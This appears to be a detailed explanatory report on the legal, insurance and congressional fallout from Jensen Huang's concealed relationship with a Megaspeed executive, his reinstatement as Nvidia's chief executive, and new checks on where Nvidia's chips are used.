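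Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors, who had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes. That case settled for $237.5 million. Sonnenfeld and his colleague Steven Tian applied both rulings to Nvidia in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Tian, 2026).

Export compliance is plausibly as central to Nvidia's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. Nvidia operated for 33 years without a chief compliance officer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026), and its board set up a committee on export controls only in November 2026. By then the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years. Plaintiffs will argue that the directors created the committee only after the harm had occurred.

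However, another committee may have handled export controls before then. If its minutes record regular reports on licences, suspicious customers and the Megaspeed investigation, the claim that the board had no system will fail. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that directors knew of warnings and deliberately did nothing.

Sonnenfeld and Tian listed the facts that would matter most, including who carried out the review that cleared Megaspeed, whether the reviewers reported to independent directors or only to managers, and whether any director knew that Huang had a personal relationship with an executive of the customer under review.

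Huang's silence may protect the other directors. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026), Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter and internal correspondence, reported that he had misled several company leaders, including general counsel Tim Teter, about the nature of the relationship. Directors can't consciously ignore something that everyone hid from them. But this defence is much weaker for the chips than for the relationship, because newspapers had been writing about Megaspeed since October 2025.

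The directors also acted once the relationship became public. Claims Journal noted that it could help them in the derivative suits if they forced Huang out because he had misled colleagues. A judge accepted a similar defence from McDonald's directors in March 2023, because the complaint itself showed that they had responded to warnings. Nvidia's directors weakened this defence by reversing their response after 11 days.

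The plaintiffs also cannot point to a clear loss. Boeing's directors faced claims after 346 people died and the company lost billions of dollars. Nvidia has not announced any fine for breaking export controls, and without one it is hard to say what poor oversight cost the company.

A suit against another chip company's directors may test the question first. *Nvidia, Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk* (LaCroix, 2026) describes a case filed in Delaware in October against the directors of Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, over their supervision of export-control compliance. An early ruling would show how readily Delaware judges extend *Marchand* from safety to trade rules.

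### Huang's duties as an officer

The strongest state-law claim is probably against Huang. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that McDonald's officers, like its directors, owe a duty of oversight, and that a senior officer's own sexual harassment breached the duty of loyalty.

That ruling concerned harassment, and it doesn't make every workplace relationship disloyal. A harasser uses the company's power against its employees, while Jennis accuses Huang of concealment. But a chief executive who hides a conflict of interest from the board prevents it from protecting the company. Nvidia has conceded much of the factual basis for a claim of concealment. In a filing on 4 December, it said senior management "failed to report their relationships" as its code of conduct and conflict-of-interest policy required.

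Exculpation would not help Huang much. Delaware companies have been able to extend it to officers since 2022, but not for claims brought in the company's name, and it never covers disloyalty. His best argument would be about harm, because Jennis must show what Nvidia lost because the directors didn't know about the relationship, such as chips it would not have sold to Megaspeed or shares it would not have bought back.

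### Access to the board's records

Plaintiffs in derivative suits must allege specific facts before they can demand documents or question witnesses. They get many of those facts by using their right under Delaware law to inspect company records before they sue.

In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. A stockholder must now describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". They normally get only formal records, such as minutes, papers given to the board and directors' independence questionnaires, and usually can't get emails or text messages. A judge can order more if the company lacks proper minutes, or if the stockholder shows a compelling need and has clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary.

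This matters a lot at Nvidia because much of the campaign for Huang's return took place in private calls. The minutes of the reinstatement meeting may record that directors discussed the government's input without showing what Trump or Vance said to each of them beforehand.

But the limits could also work against the directors. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff pointed to minutes that didn't mention food safety to argue that the board had not discussed it. If Megaspeed hardly appears in Nvidia's minutes for 2025, the company can't easily answer with emails it has refused to hand over. Jennis sued only 11 days after Nvidia announced the reinstatement, which was probably too soon to have obtained and used the minutes.

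### What investors must prove in federal court

*Kistenmacher* rests on the main federal rule against securities fraud, known as Rule 10b-5. The investors have to prove each of these points:

- **A false or misleading statement.** It must matter to a reasonable investor. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone doesn't break this rule, but a half-truth can. Huang had no general duty to announce an affair, but once he called his dealings with Megaspeed's executive "completely normal", he had to avoid leaving out facts that made this misleading.
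- **Intent.** The speaker must have known that the statement was misleading or been extremely reckless about it. The complaint must contain facts that make this at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.
- **Reliance.** Investors must have depended on the statement when they bought. Judges presume this for widely traded shares, on the theory that the price reflects public information, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price.
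- **Loss.** The price must have fallen because the truth came out, and not for some other reason.

Investors normally can't get internal documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is adequate. Huang has testified to Congress twice about what he and Nvidia knew, which partly makes up for this. Levine expects the investor chosen to lead the case to file a new complaint, which can quote that testimony.

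Reliance should be the easiest point for plaintiffs to establish. Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026) reports that Nvidia tried and failed to rebut the presumption of reliance in an older suit over sales to cryptocurrency miners.

### The code of conduct

One theory is that Nvidia misled investors by publishing a code of conduct that its chief executive was breaking. The plaintiff in *Kistenmacher* makes a version of this claim, alleging that Nvidia didn't disclose relationships that violated the code.

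The federal appeals court for the western states rejected a very similar theory in 2017. Hewlett-Packard had promoted high ethical standards under Mark Hurd, who resigned after he broke them. Investors sued, but the judges held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", meaning that it sets out how people should behave without promising that everyone does. They added that public companies have to disclose their codes, so treating every breach as fraud would make companies liable for following the disclosure rules.

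That decision binds Charles Breyer, the judge in *Kistenmacher*. The investors would need a more concrete statement, such as a claim that Nvidia had checked its executives' relationships and found no conflicts. In New York, investors in the jewellery company Signet overcame this obstacle because Signet had cited its code in response to specific allegations of sexual harassment. Signet later settled for $240 million.

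Nvidia's filing of 4 December may give investors a better version of the theory. The company admitted "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure accurate reporting, and said its senior management had not set the right "tone at the top". It also said investors should no longer rely on a report by its auditor, PwC, on the effectiveness of those controls as of 25 January 2026.

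A chief executive has to certify his company's controls, so Huang may have vouched for Nvidia's while breaking a disclosure rule himself. The certification is more specific than a general commitment to integrity. But Nvidia said the weaknesses caused no misstatement of its past results, and Huang could argue that he sincerely thought the controls worked and never connected a private relationship with financial reporting.

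### The denials of chip diversion

Nvidia's denials about Megaspeed are a better basis for a fraud claim. On 9 October 2025 a spokesman told the New York Times that Nvidia's compliance team had looked into Megaspeed, visited its data centres several times and "found no evidence of diversion". The *Schnipper* complaint includes the statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026) also lists it among the disputed statements in *Kistenmacher*.

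Huang's testimony has made that statement look much worse. The rule forbids half-truths of this kind, and an investor who read in October 2025 that Nvidia had checked Megaspeed and found nothing would surely have wanted to know that Nvidia had banned it four months earlier.

Nvidia can answer that "no evidence" was literally true, because it still says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. It can also argue that Megaspeed was too small to matter to investors. The $4.6 billion of chips that Bloomberg traced over almost three years equals about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. But that comparison leaves out the main reason investors cared about Megaspeed, which was that a smuggling case could threaten Nvidia's export licences and its standing in Washington.

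Intent is harder to prove for the October 2025 statement, because a spokesman may not have known what the general counsel knew. Huang's own statements avoid this problem, and the easiest to attack is his statement on 29 October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. It is precise and hard to reconcile with inspections that Megaspeed had blocked. But only people who bought after that date could have relied on it, and the proposed class period ended two weeks later, so it covers few of the investors.

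The investors may also struggle to connect their losses to the chips. According to Levine, the complaint relies on price falls of $7.97 on 9 November, $9.78 on 10 November and $7.54 on 12 November. These total $25.29 a share, but the net fall was $20.45 because the shares rose on 11 November. The news on those days was mostly about the affair, the board's inquiry and the resignation, and none of it showed that the denials were false. Courts in the western states don't usually accept news of an investigation, by itself, as proof that the truth has come out.

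The shares fell again in December when Huang acknowledged smuggling, and when reports came out that Nvidia would file late. Nvidia has since said it is examining possible export violations, re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan and reviewing its disclosures in light of the hearings. A new complaint could include these later events, which fit the diversion theory better. If the review leads Nvidia to correct anything it said about Megaspeed, investors would have much stronger evidence of a false statement.

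It's too early to estimate what Nvidia might pay. Claims Journal put the fall in Nvidia's market value during the class period at about $1 trillion, and noted that settlements tend to be a smaller percentage of the loss when the loss is larger. A settlement of 0.1% of that loss would cost $1 billion. The largest settlement on record, in the Enron case, was $7.2 billion.

Such cases can last for years. Investors first sued in the cryptocurrency case in 2018, and on 24 November 2026 they asked a judge to approve a $290 million settlement with Nvidia and Huang, according to BLB&G's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*. The settlement equals less than six hours of Nvidia's revenue at its latest sales rate.

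The outside directors are at more risk from the derivative claims in *Schnipper*. Steve Schnipper alleges that Nvidia's proxy statements were false, and in the western states a plaintiff can win that kind of claim by proving negligence instead of intent. But he must also show that something stockholders approved in the proxy votes caused the loss, and it isn't obvious that re-electing the directors caused Nvidia's trouble with Megaspeed.

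### How the insurance works

Directors' and officers' insurance usually has three parts. Insurers call them sides:

- **Side A** pays for individual directors and officers when the company can't or won't cover their costs.
- **Side B** reimburses the company when it does cover those costs.
- **Side C** pays for securities claims against the company itself.

Side A coverage matters most in derivative suits. Delaware law allows a company to pay its directors' legal fees, and often their settlements in other cases, but not what they owe the company in a derivative suit, since Nvidia would then be paying itself.

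Nvidia has up to $950 million of insurance cover for its directors and officers, Claims Journal reported, citing the trade publication The Insurer. That maximum is four times what Boeing's directors settled for. Claims Journal also reported that Nvidia has no Side C cover, which would insure the company itself, and called this unusual for an American public company.

Nvidia probably could have bought this insurance. *Recent Developments for Directors*, by Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues, reports that many insurers are competing to sell it. Rik Goyton of the insurance broker CAC told Reuters that Nvidia's balance sheet is larger than those of many insurers, so it may have seen little value in paying them to take the risk. Nvidia has more than $50 billion in cash reserves and can afford to pay a large settlement itself.

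Most of these policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the events behind them took place. The company must notify its insurers promptly of each claim. Insurers normally treat suits about the same facts as one claim, dated from the first suit. All four Nvidia suits could therefore share a single coverage limit, although lawyers could argue that the reinstatement was a separate event.

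The retention is the amount the policyholder pays before the insurer starts to pay, like the excess on a car policy. It normally applies to Sides B and C. Side A often has none, because it covers people whose company isn't paying their costs.

Conduct exclusions remove cover for deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit. They usually apply only after a final court judgment, so insurers pay defence costs until then and often pay for a settlement. Under most policies, one person's fraud doesn't remove cover for the others, so an outside director would not lose protection because of something Huang had done. Delaware's courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly, according to Business Law Today's *Delaware Continues Policyholder-Friendly Momentum on Key D&O Insurance Issues*.

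### An invented claim

Suppose Nvidia settles the class action for $1 billion after spending $60 million on its defence. Suppose also that the directors settle the derivative suits for $300 million after spending $40 million on theirs, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers receive $60 million of that settlement as their fee. These figures and the $50 million retention are invented. The table compares cover for individuals alone with a policy that has all three sides and the same $950 million limit.

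| In millions of dollars | Side A only | Sides A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative settlement, paid by insurers | 300 | 300 |
| Directors' defence, paid by Nvidia | 40 | 40 (below the retention) |
| Class action, paid by insurers | 0 | 650 (all that is left of the limit) |
| Class action, paid by Nvidia | 1,060 | 410 |
| Nvidia's receipts from the derivative settlement | 240 | 240 |
| **Nvidia's net cost** | **860** | **210** |
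| **Cover left for directors** | **650** | **0** |

The directors pay nothing in either case. The broader policy saves Nvidia $650 million but leaves the directors without cover if someone sues them again over the same events. Side A cover alone protects them better, so it may suit directors who expect more lawsuits.

If a trial ended in a final ruling that a director had committed deliberate fraud, the insurers could refuse to pay that director's share and might try to recover the defence costs. Directors therefore have a reason to settle, and so do the plaintiffs, who would rather collect from insurers than from an individual.

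Huang's wealth makes him an exception. Joel Fleming, a lawyer who represents shareholders, told Reuters that Huang's personal exposure for securities fraud is "theoretically much larger than $950 million", but that the plaintiffs would presumably try to collect from Nvidia first. If they collect from Nvidia, its current stockholders will pay for most of the settlement, including investors who bought their shares before the alleged deception and never sold them.

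## How did Congress respond?

Members of both parties attacked Huang's reinstatement within hours. In the first three days of December, they questioned Huang twice and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, once. Huang admitted that smugglers get Nvidia's chips into China and that he hadn't told the board or the government about his relationship with Alice Huang. Lawmakers learned much less about how Trump and Vance persuaded the directors. Congress can make the directors testify about that, but it can't remove Huang.

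### The first reactions

Republicans who commented on 23 November mostly asked about the government's security assurance. John Cornyn, a senator from Texas, wrote, "No national security risk? Based on what?" (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*). He also asked whether the FBI had warned Jensen Huang about Alice Huang and, if so, whether he had ignored the warning.

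Senator John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had advised Nvidia's board, what they had said, and why the board had concluded there was no risk, according to The New York Times' *Sen. John Curtis demands answers on government's role in Nvidia CEO reinstatement* (2026). The answers would show whether officials had assessed Huang or only passed on the president's wishes.

Some Republicans objected to the reinstatement itself. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska said that Huang's "behavior does not support reinstatement" and cited the board's own doubts about his candour. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said the danger of extortion was "risk enough to not rehire Huang" (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill*). Mollman, in *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return*, names Don Bacon as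 the only one of four Republican critics who explicitly opposed the return, but the list omits Ricketts and Cramer.

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the matter was "not resolved because Jensen Huang has his job back". He and Cramer called for stricter export controls.

Democrats focused on Trump. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, said that no president who has invested in a company should take part in its board's decisions. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, accused Trump of putting his own finances and his billionaire friends ahead of national security. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Elizabeth Warren wanted the administration to name the officials who gave "input". She and four other senior Democratic senators also issued a statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Joint Statement from Senators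 Cantwell, Coons, Warren, Wyden & Reed* (2026).

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, suggested that Congress investigate who had bet on Nvidia's shares before the announcement. Trump reportedly decided to help Huang around Friday 20 November, the last full trading day before the shares jumped. Gallego's suggestion would be the easiest to check because brokers keep records of that day's trades, including any unusually large purchases of options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares rose.

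Major reports from that day don't name any member of Congress who praised the decision. Mascaro and Jalonick wrote that senior Republicans were mostly quiet and that the more forceful critics, such as Cornyn and Bacon, tended to be leaving Congress. The silence is hard to interpret, since a senator who said nothing may have approved of Huang's return, or disapproved but not wanted to quarrel with Trump.

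### Huang's closed interview

On Tuesday 1 December, Huang answered questions in private from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on competition with China. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026) reports that the interview took nearly 12 hours, with interruptions for votes and food. Congressional staff asked most of the questions. They can often learn more from a witness this way than members can in a public hearing, where each member usually has only about five minutes.

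The only lawmakers who took part were the two Republican chairmen, Brian Mast of Florida and John Moolenaar of Michigan, and the committees' senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks of New York and Ro Khanna of California. Other Democrats protested at being shut out, according to *Jensen Huang faces lawmakers, denies providing sensitive information to alleged spy* (Boggs and St. George, 2026).

Huang changed his position on smuggling in this interview, two days before he did so in public. Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. In *Willful blindness*, Curi (2026) reports that a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted". Mast complained that Huang often answered "I don't know" or "I don't recall", and accused him of "willful blindness".

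Mast also said Huang had a security clearance and had told the lawmakers he didn't know that it required him to disclose relationships with foreign nationals. His failure to disclose the relationship to security officials could matter more than his silence towards the board. Federal rules require people with clearances to report close personal ties to foreigners so that security officers can look for attempts to recruit or blackmail them. Huang's ignorance of the rule might help him against an accusation of deliberate concealment, but the officials responsible for his clearance still lost the chance to warn him.

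This interview is also the source of Khanna's secondhand account of Vance's call to the board and Huang's testimony about his calls and texts with Trump.

Moolenaar said that evening that Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit". He was harsher on 6 December, saying Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth", according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026).

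### Where Teter contradicted Huang

The same four lawmakers questioned Teter for nine hours on Wednesday 2 December. They described his testimony to reporters before the public could read it. CBS News published *Read the full transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter's testimony* on 7 December.

Teter contradicted Huang most clearly over who ran export compliance, which means ensuring that Nvidia's sales obey US controls. Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*. According to a Republican summary of the interview, Huang repeatedly described Teter as responsible for compliance, customer checks and contacts with the government. Meeks said of Teter's own answer, "Well, it really wasn't him", in Paoletto (2026), *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen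 Huang*.

Meeks said that Teter had described about 52 people who worked on compliance but had not made clear who reported to him. Meeks concluded that "no one" was really in charge. That would be worse for Nvidia than a lie by either man, because a company can replace a dishonest executive more easily than it can reconstruct years of unsupervised checks.

Both men could have been describing the same arrangement. A general counsel can have the final say on legal questions while dozens of people in other departments do the daily checks. Huang's account of Megaspeed gives his version some support, because Teter put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. Someone with no authority over compliance couldn't have stopped sales to a customer that had bought billions of dollars of chips.

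IANS's *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview* (2026) lists other differences. Mast said the two men disagreed about Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed and the size of its customers. Moolenaar said they also disagreed about the company's security policies, the diversion of chips and the chips' military use in China. The revenue dispute should be the easiest to settle, because Nvidia's invoices would show which man was right.

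Other differences the lawmakers described aren't really contradictions. Huang said he took his own phone and laptop to China, while Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, said he himself normally took loaner devices, which a company can wipe or discard after a trip. Together, the statements suggest that Huang was less careful than Teter, or that Nvidia had no firm rule.

According to Meeks, Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia handling government relations in China. Jensen Huang had left this out. She asked during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when Jensen Huang was also there, almost a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told Teter about the request, and Meeks understood that Teter had advised against it.

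There's no report that Alice Huang got the job, and it was right to tell the company's lawyer about her request. But Teter could not judge the request properly without knowing about the affair, and Mast believed he was "truthfully not aware" of it.

Moolenaar also said that Teter had earlier joined a call with Jensen Huang and Alice Huang about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, again without knowing about the relationship. If that's right, Jensen Huang discussed a customer's legal trouble while hiding a conflict of interest from the lawyer advising him. This wouldn't show that he told Teter to approach US officials about the case, but it would connect him more closely to those approaches than the public record had before.

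The two Republican chairmen disagreed about how honest Teter had been. Mast called him "beyond forthright". Moolenaar thought Teter couldn't give straight answers about compliance, and was shocked when Teter said he had never heard of China's Ministry of State Security. Moolenaar also said Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Moolenaar, Nvidia secured its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, by promising not to move critical technology to the United States. IANS noted that no public filing confirms this.

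Nvidia's response did not address the contradiction. The company said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and highlighted new security measures.

### The Senate hearing

On Thursday 3 December, Huang testified in public for about three hours as the only witness before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls as well as banks. Tim Scott, the chairman, told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", according to Hendrix.

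Warren said the main questions were about how Huang had put national security at risk for profit, not about whom he had slept with. She accused him of lying when Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted to China. "It was not a lie," he answered. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

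That reply defends what he said about Megaspeed, but not his May 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion by anyone. It also depends on what he knew and when. NPR reported that he learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Both dates could be right if he heard about the investigation in 2024 and only began to take it seriously a year later. But anyone who knows that the government is investigating a customer for diversion already knows that it might be happening.

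Warren also asked whether Nvidia's applications for export licences had accurately described the risk that China's military would get its chips. Huang defended the company's argument that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. The Commerce Department has those applications, and federal law lets the responsible committees see them, so senators could compare them with what Nvidia knew at the time.

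John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked about Huang's judgement. A businesswoman whose company was buying billions of dollars of his chips had become personally close to him. AP reported the exchange:

- "That didn't raise any red flags?" Kennedy asked.
- "No red flags," Huang replied.

Huang then conceded that he should have been more careful, and Kennedy asked him what the first clue had been. Huang's answer is especially hard to accept for the last part of the relationship. He testified that it lasted into 2026, but Nvidia had stopped selling to his partner's company, Megaspeed, in June 2025, and his own lawyer had banned the company from buying.

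Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat from Nevada, said she didn't know whether she was hearing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Huang's explanation was closer to incompetence. He said he had spent 30 years on engineering and building the company, and until recently "did not see clearly enough" its place in geopolitics. NPR reported that senators were deeply sceptical. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that he spent much of 2025 lobbying Washington about chip sales to China.

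Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, made perhaps the most serious new allegation. He said that Teter had testified the previous day that he could help shape Commerce's export rules before they came out, and that he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Companies often advise the government on rules that affect them, but giving an unpublished draft to the companies it would restrict could let them stock up on chips before the rule took effect. How serious this is depends on whether the drafts were secret and whether Commerce had agreed to share them.

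Democrats also asked about money. Huang confirmed a $25 million donation towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, and said he had attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. AP names Huang as the donor, while an AFP report in The Straits Times names Nvidia. If Nvidia paid, it used stockholders' money. The donation came about two months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The timing doesn't prove there was a bargain, but it is a good reason for Congress to ask for the correspondence.

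Huang's only concession about what he told the board was that he had not reported the relationship with Alice Huang. It did not cover his answers to the directors on the two occasions that matter most to the reinstatement. The directors expressed confidence in him on 8 November, presumably after asking him about the first news reports, and said they were satisfied with his candour after meeting him again later that month. His answers would show whether he misled them and whether he told them anything new before they reinstated him.

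### What lawmakers demanded next

Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all records and correspondence about the matter, however "tangential" they might seem. The demand has some force even without a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents), because destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime. It is also practical, given Huang's habit of deleting texts.

Scott and Warren said they were open to subpoenaing the whole board, Lotz and Pantazi reported. NPR wrote that senators wanted to know what the directors knew about the affair and about how chips reached China. The senators should also ask each director separately about calls from Trump and Vance, because ten separate accounts would be harder to edit than one company statement.

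In mid-November the Senate Banking Committee asked Huang and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify or face subpoenas, according to Pringle's *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (2026). ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026) reports that Lutnick then backed out of an appearance and Scott raised the possibility of a subpoena. After further negotiations involving the White House, Lutnick agreed to testify publicly on 17 December.

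Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, didn't want to rely on that promise, so during Huang's hearing he asked the committee to authorise a subpoena for Lutnick in advance. The committee approved his motion by voice vote, without audible opposition. If Lutnick fails to appear, Scott can issue the subpoena without asking the committee again.

The senators' main question for Lutnick is whether his department held back action against Megaspeed. Some people in the administration had come to believe it did. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said publicly that other departments had agreed to restrict the company but that Commerce "has the pen". The government added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist later in November, according to IANS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Senators can also ask Lutnick what he did after receiving Marco Rubio's classified memo about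 Huang and Alice Huang.

### What Congress can compel

A congressional invitation, unlike a subpoena, has no legal force. In June 2026, Huang declined the Senate Banking Committee's invitation to a hearing on AI (*Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026). The Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress may use a subpoena to gather information for possible laws, but not solely to expose someone's private affairs. Export controls and presidential pressure on companies easily qualify as subjects for legislation, but the details of Huang's marriage don't.

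| Witness | Can Congress compel testimony? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Teter and Nvidia's directors | Yes | They can refuse answers that might incriminate them |
| Nvidia, for its records | Yes | Arguments over confidential legal advice |
| Lutnick | In principle | The Justice Department may decline to prosecute if he refuses |
| Trump and Vance | No court has ordered it for a serving president or vice-president | The separation of powers |
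| Alice Huang | Not while she is in China | US subpoenas don't reach a foreign citizen abroad |

Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute someone who defies a subpoena. A conviction for contempt of Congress carries between one month and a year in jail, and two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in 2024. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. In 2019 the House held an earlier commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, in contempt over documents about the census, and the Justice Department refused to prosecute him. Todd Blanche would have to decide whether to prosecute Lutnick, who serves in the same cabinet.

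The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a witness to comply. The law that allows this generally excludes federal officials acting in their official role, so it would work much better against Nvidia's directors than against Lutnick. This is another reason for senators to start with the directors, who heard the government's assurance directly and can't themselves claim a president's privileges.

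Witnesses who do appear can face up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to Congress about something important. Answering "I don't recall" is much safer, because a prosecutor has to prove that the witness did remember. The contradiction between Huang's and Teter's accounts wouldn't be enough for a perjury case, since each could sincerely have believed that the other was in charge.

By law, intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities, so the committees can ask in private for the evidence behind the security assurance. That may be the quickest way to answer Curtis's questions, but the public might never learn the answers.

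The current committees have little time left before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so Democrats will have to issue new ones. Warren is due to take over the Banking Committee from Scott, and Jim Himes of Connecticut is expected to lead House Intelligence. Himes met Huang for 45 minutes on 2 December and has said Congress still expects Huang to testify.

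### Can Congress undo the reinstatement?

Congress has no power to dismiss the chief executive of a private company. Nvidia's directors can remove Huang by majority vote, and its stockholders can replace the directors.

A law that removed Huang by name would probably be unconstitutional. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named government employees whom a House committee had judged subversive. A law barring Huang by name from running Nvidia would look very similar.

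A general rule would be easier to defend. Congress could, for instance, require the heads of companies that sell controlled chips to pass a security check and report close ties to foreign customers. If Huang failed the check, Nvidia would have to choose between keeping him and selling those chips. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

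Congress is more likely to affect Huang's job by finding something that changes the directors' minds. In September 2016 John Stumpf, the head of Wells Fargo, appeared before the same Senate committee after his employees had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Warren told him to resign, and about three weeks later he did. But unlike Stumpf, Huang had a president campaigning for him, and Nvidia's shares jumped by nearly a third on the news that he was staying.

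## What new checks on chip sales followed, and could they work?

On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its AI chips would have to run software that can verify where the chips are. By 6 December Congress was close to passing a law that could require similar checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Both measures could expose chips smuggled to China, but they would do little about a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department's new licence rules address such rentals more directly.

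### What Nvidia offered

Some of these measures are older than the scandal, and others affect only Nvidia's own organisation:

| Measure | When it began | What it asks of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to customers' sites after delivery | By 2025 | Access, though Megaspeed blocked some inspections |
| Fleet Intelligence, software that identifies and locates chips | 2025 | Nothing; optional for most customers |
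| Fleet Intelligence for would-be official partners in Southeast Asia | Reported on 6 November 2026 | Registration, if they want partner status |
| Board committee on national security and export controls | 17 November | Nothing |
| Chief compliance officer | 23 November | Nothing |
| Fleet Intelligence for all non-US "neoclouds" | Announced on 30 November | Installation |
| New intelligence and security executives | 30 November | Nothing |

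Fleet Intelligence is a free program that helps data-centre operators monitor the health of their GPUs. Nvidia originally presented it as a management tool and said any location check would be opt-in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. That made it nearly useless against smugglers, who could decline to install it. At the Senate hearing, Huang called the program "a new technology" to help detect and prevent smuggling, Mollman reported.

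Nvidia had begun to impose conditions on cloud companies in Southeast Asia shortly before Huang admitted the affair. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that these companies had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. The New York Times had published its first report on Alice Huang eight days earlier, so the publicity may have contributed to the change.

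The rule of 30 November goes further because it covers neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. But Nvidia gave no start date, and 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that the company didn't make clear whether customers must add the software to chips they already own. A trading company that buys chips and never rents them out would apparently fall outside the rule.

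The tool also appears to cover only a small share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which may be fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed alone. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per chip, Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter would equal sales of about 3.4 million chips.

Nvidia changed its plans for the compliance officer within a week. The officer will now report to "the CEO and Board of Directors", according to Nvidia, rather than to a committee of directors. Bonifacic (2026) pointed out the change in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The officer can still take bad news to the directors, but will be a weaker check on Huang than the first plan suggested. The chief security officer and the head of a new national security team will also report to Huang.

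### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature. A correct one shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and the fresh random number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
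4. The server measures how long the exchange took and works out how far away the chip could be.

The calculation for the last step is:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km in total, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. (Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious investigator would use 150 km.)

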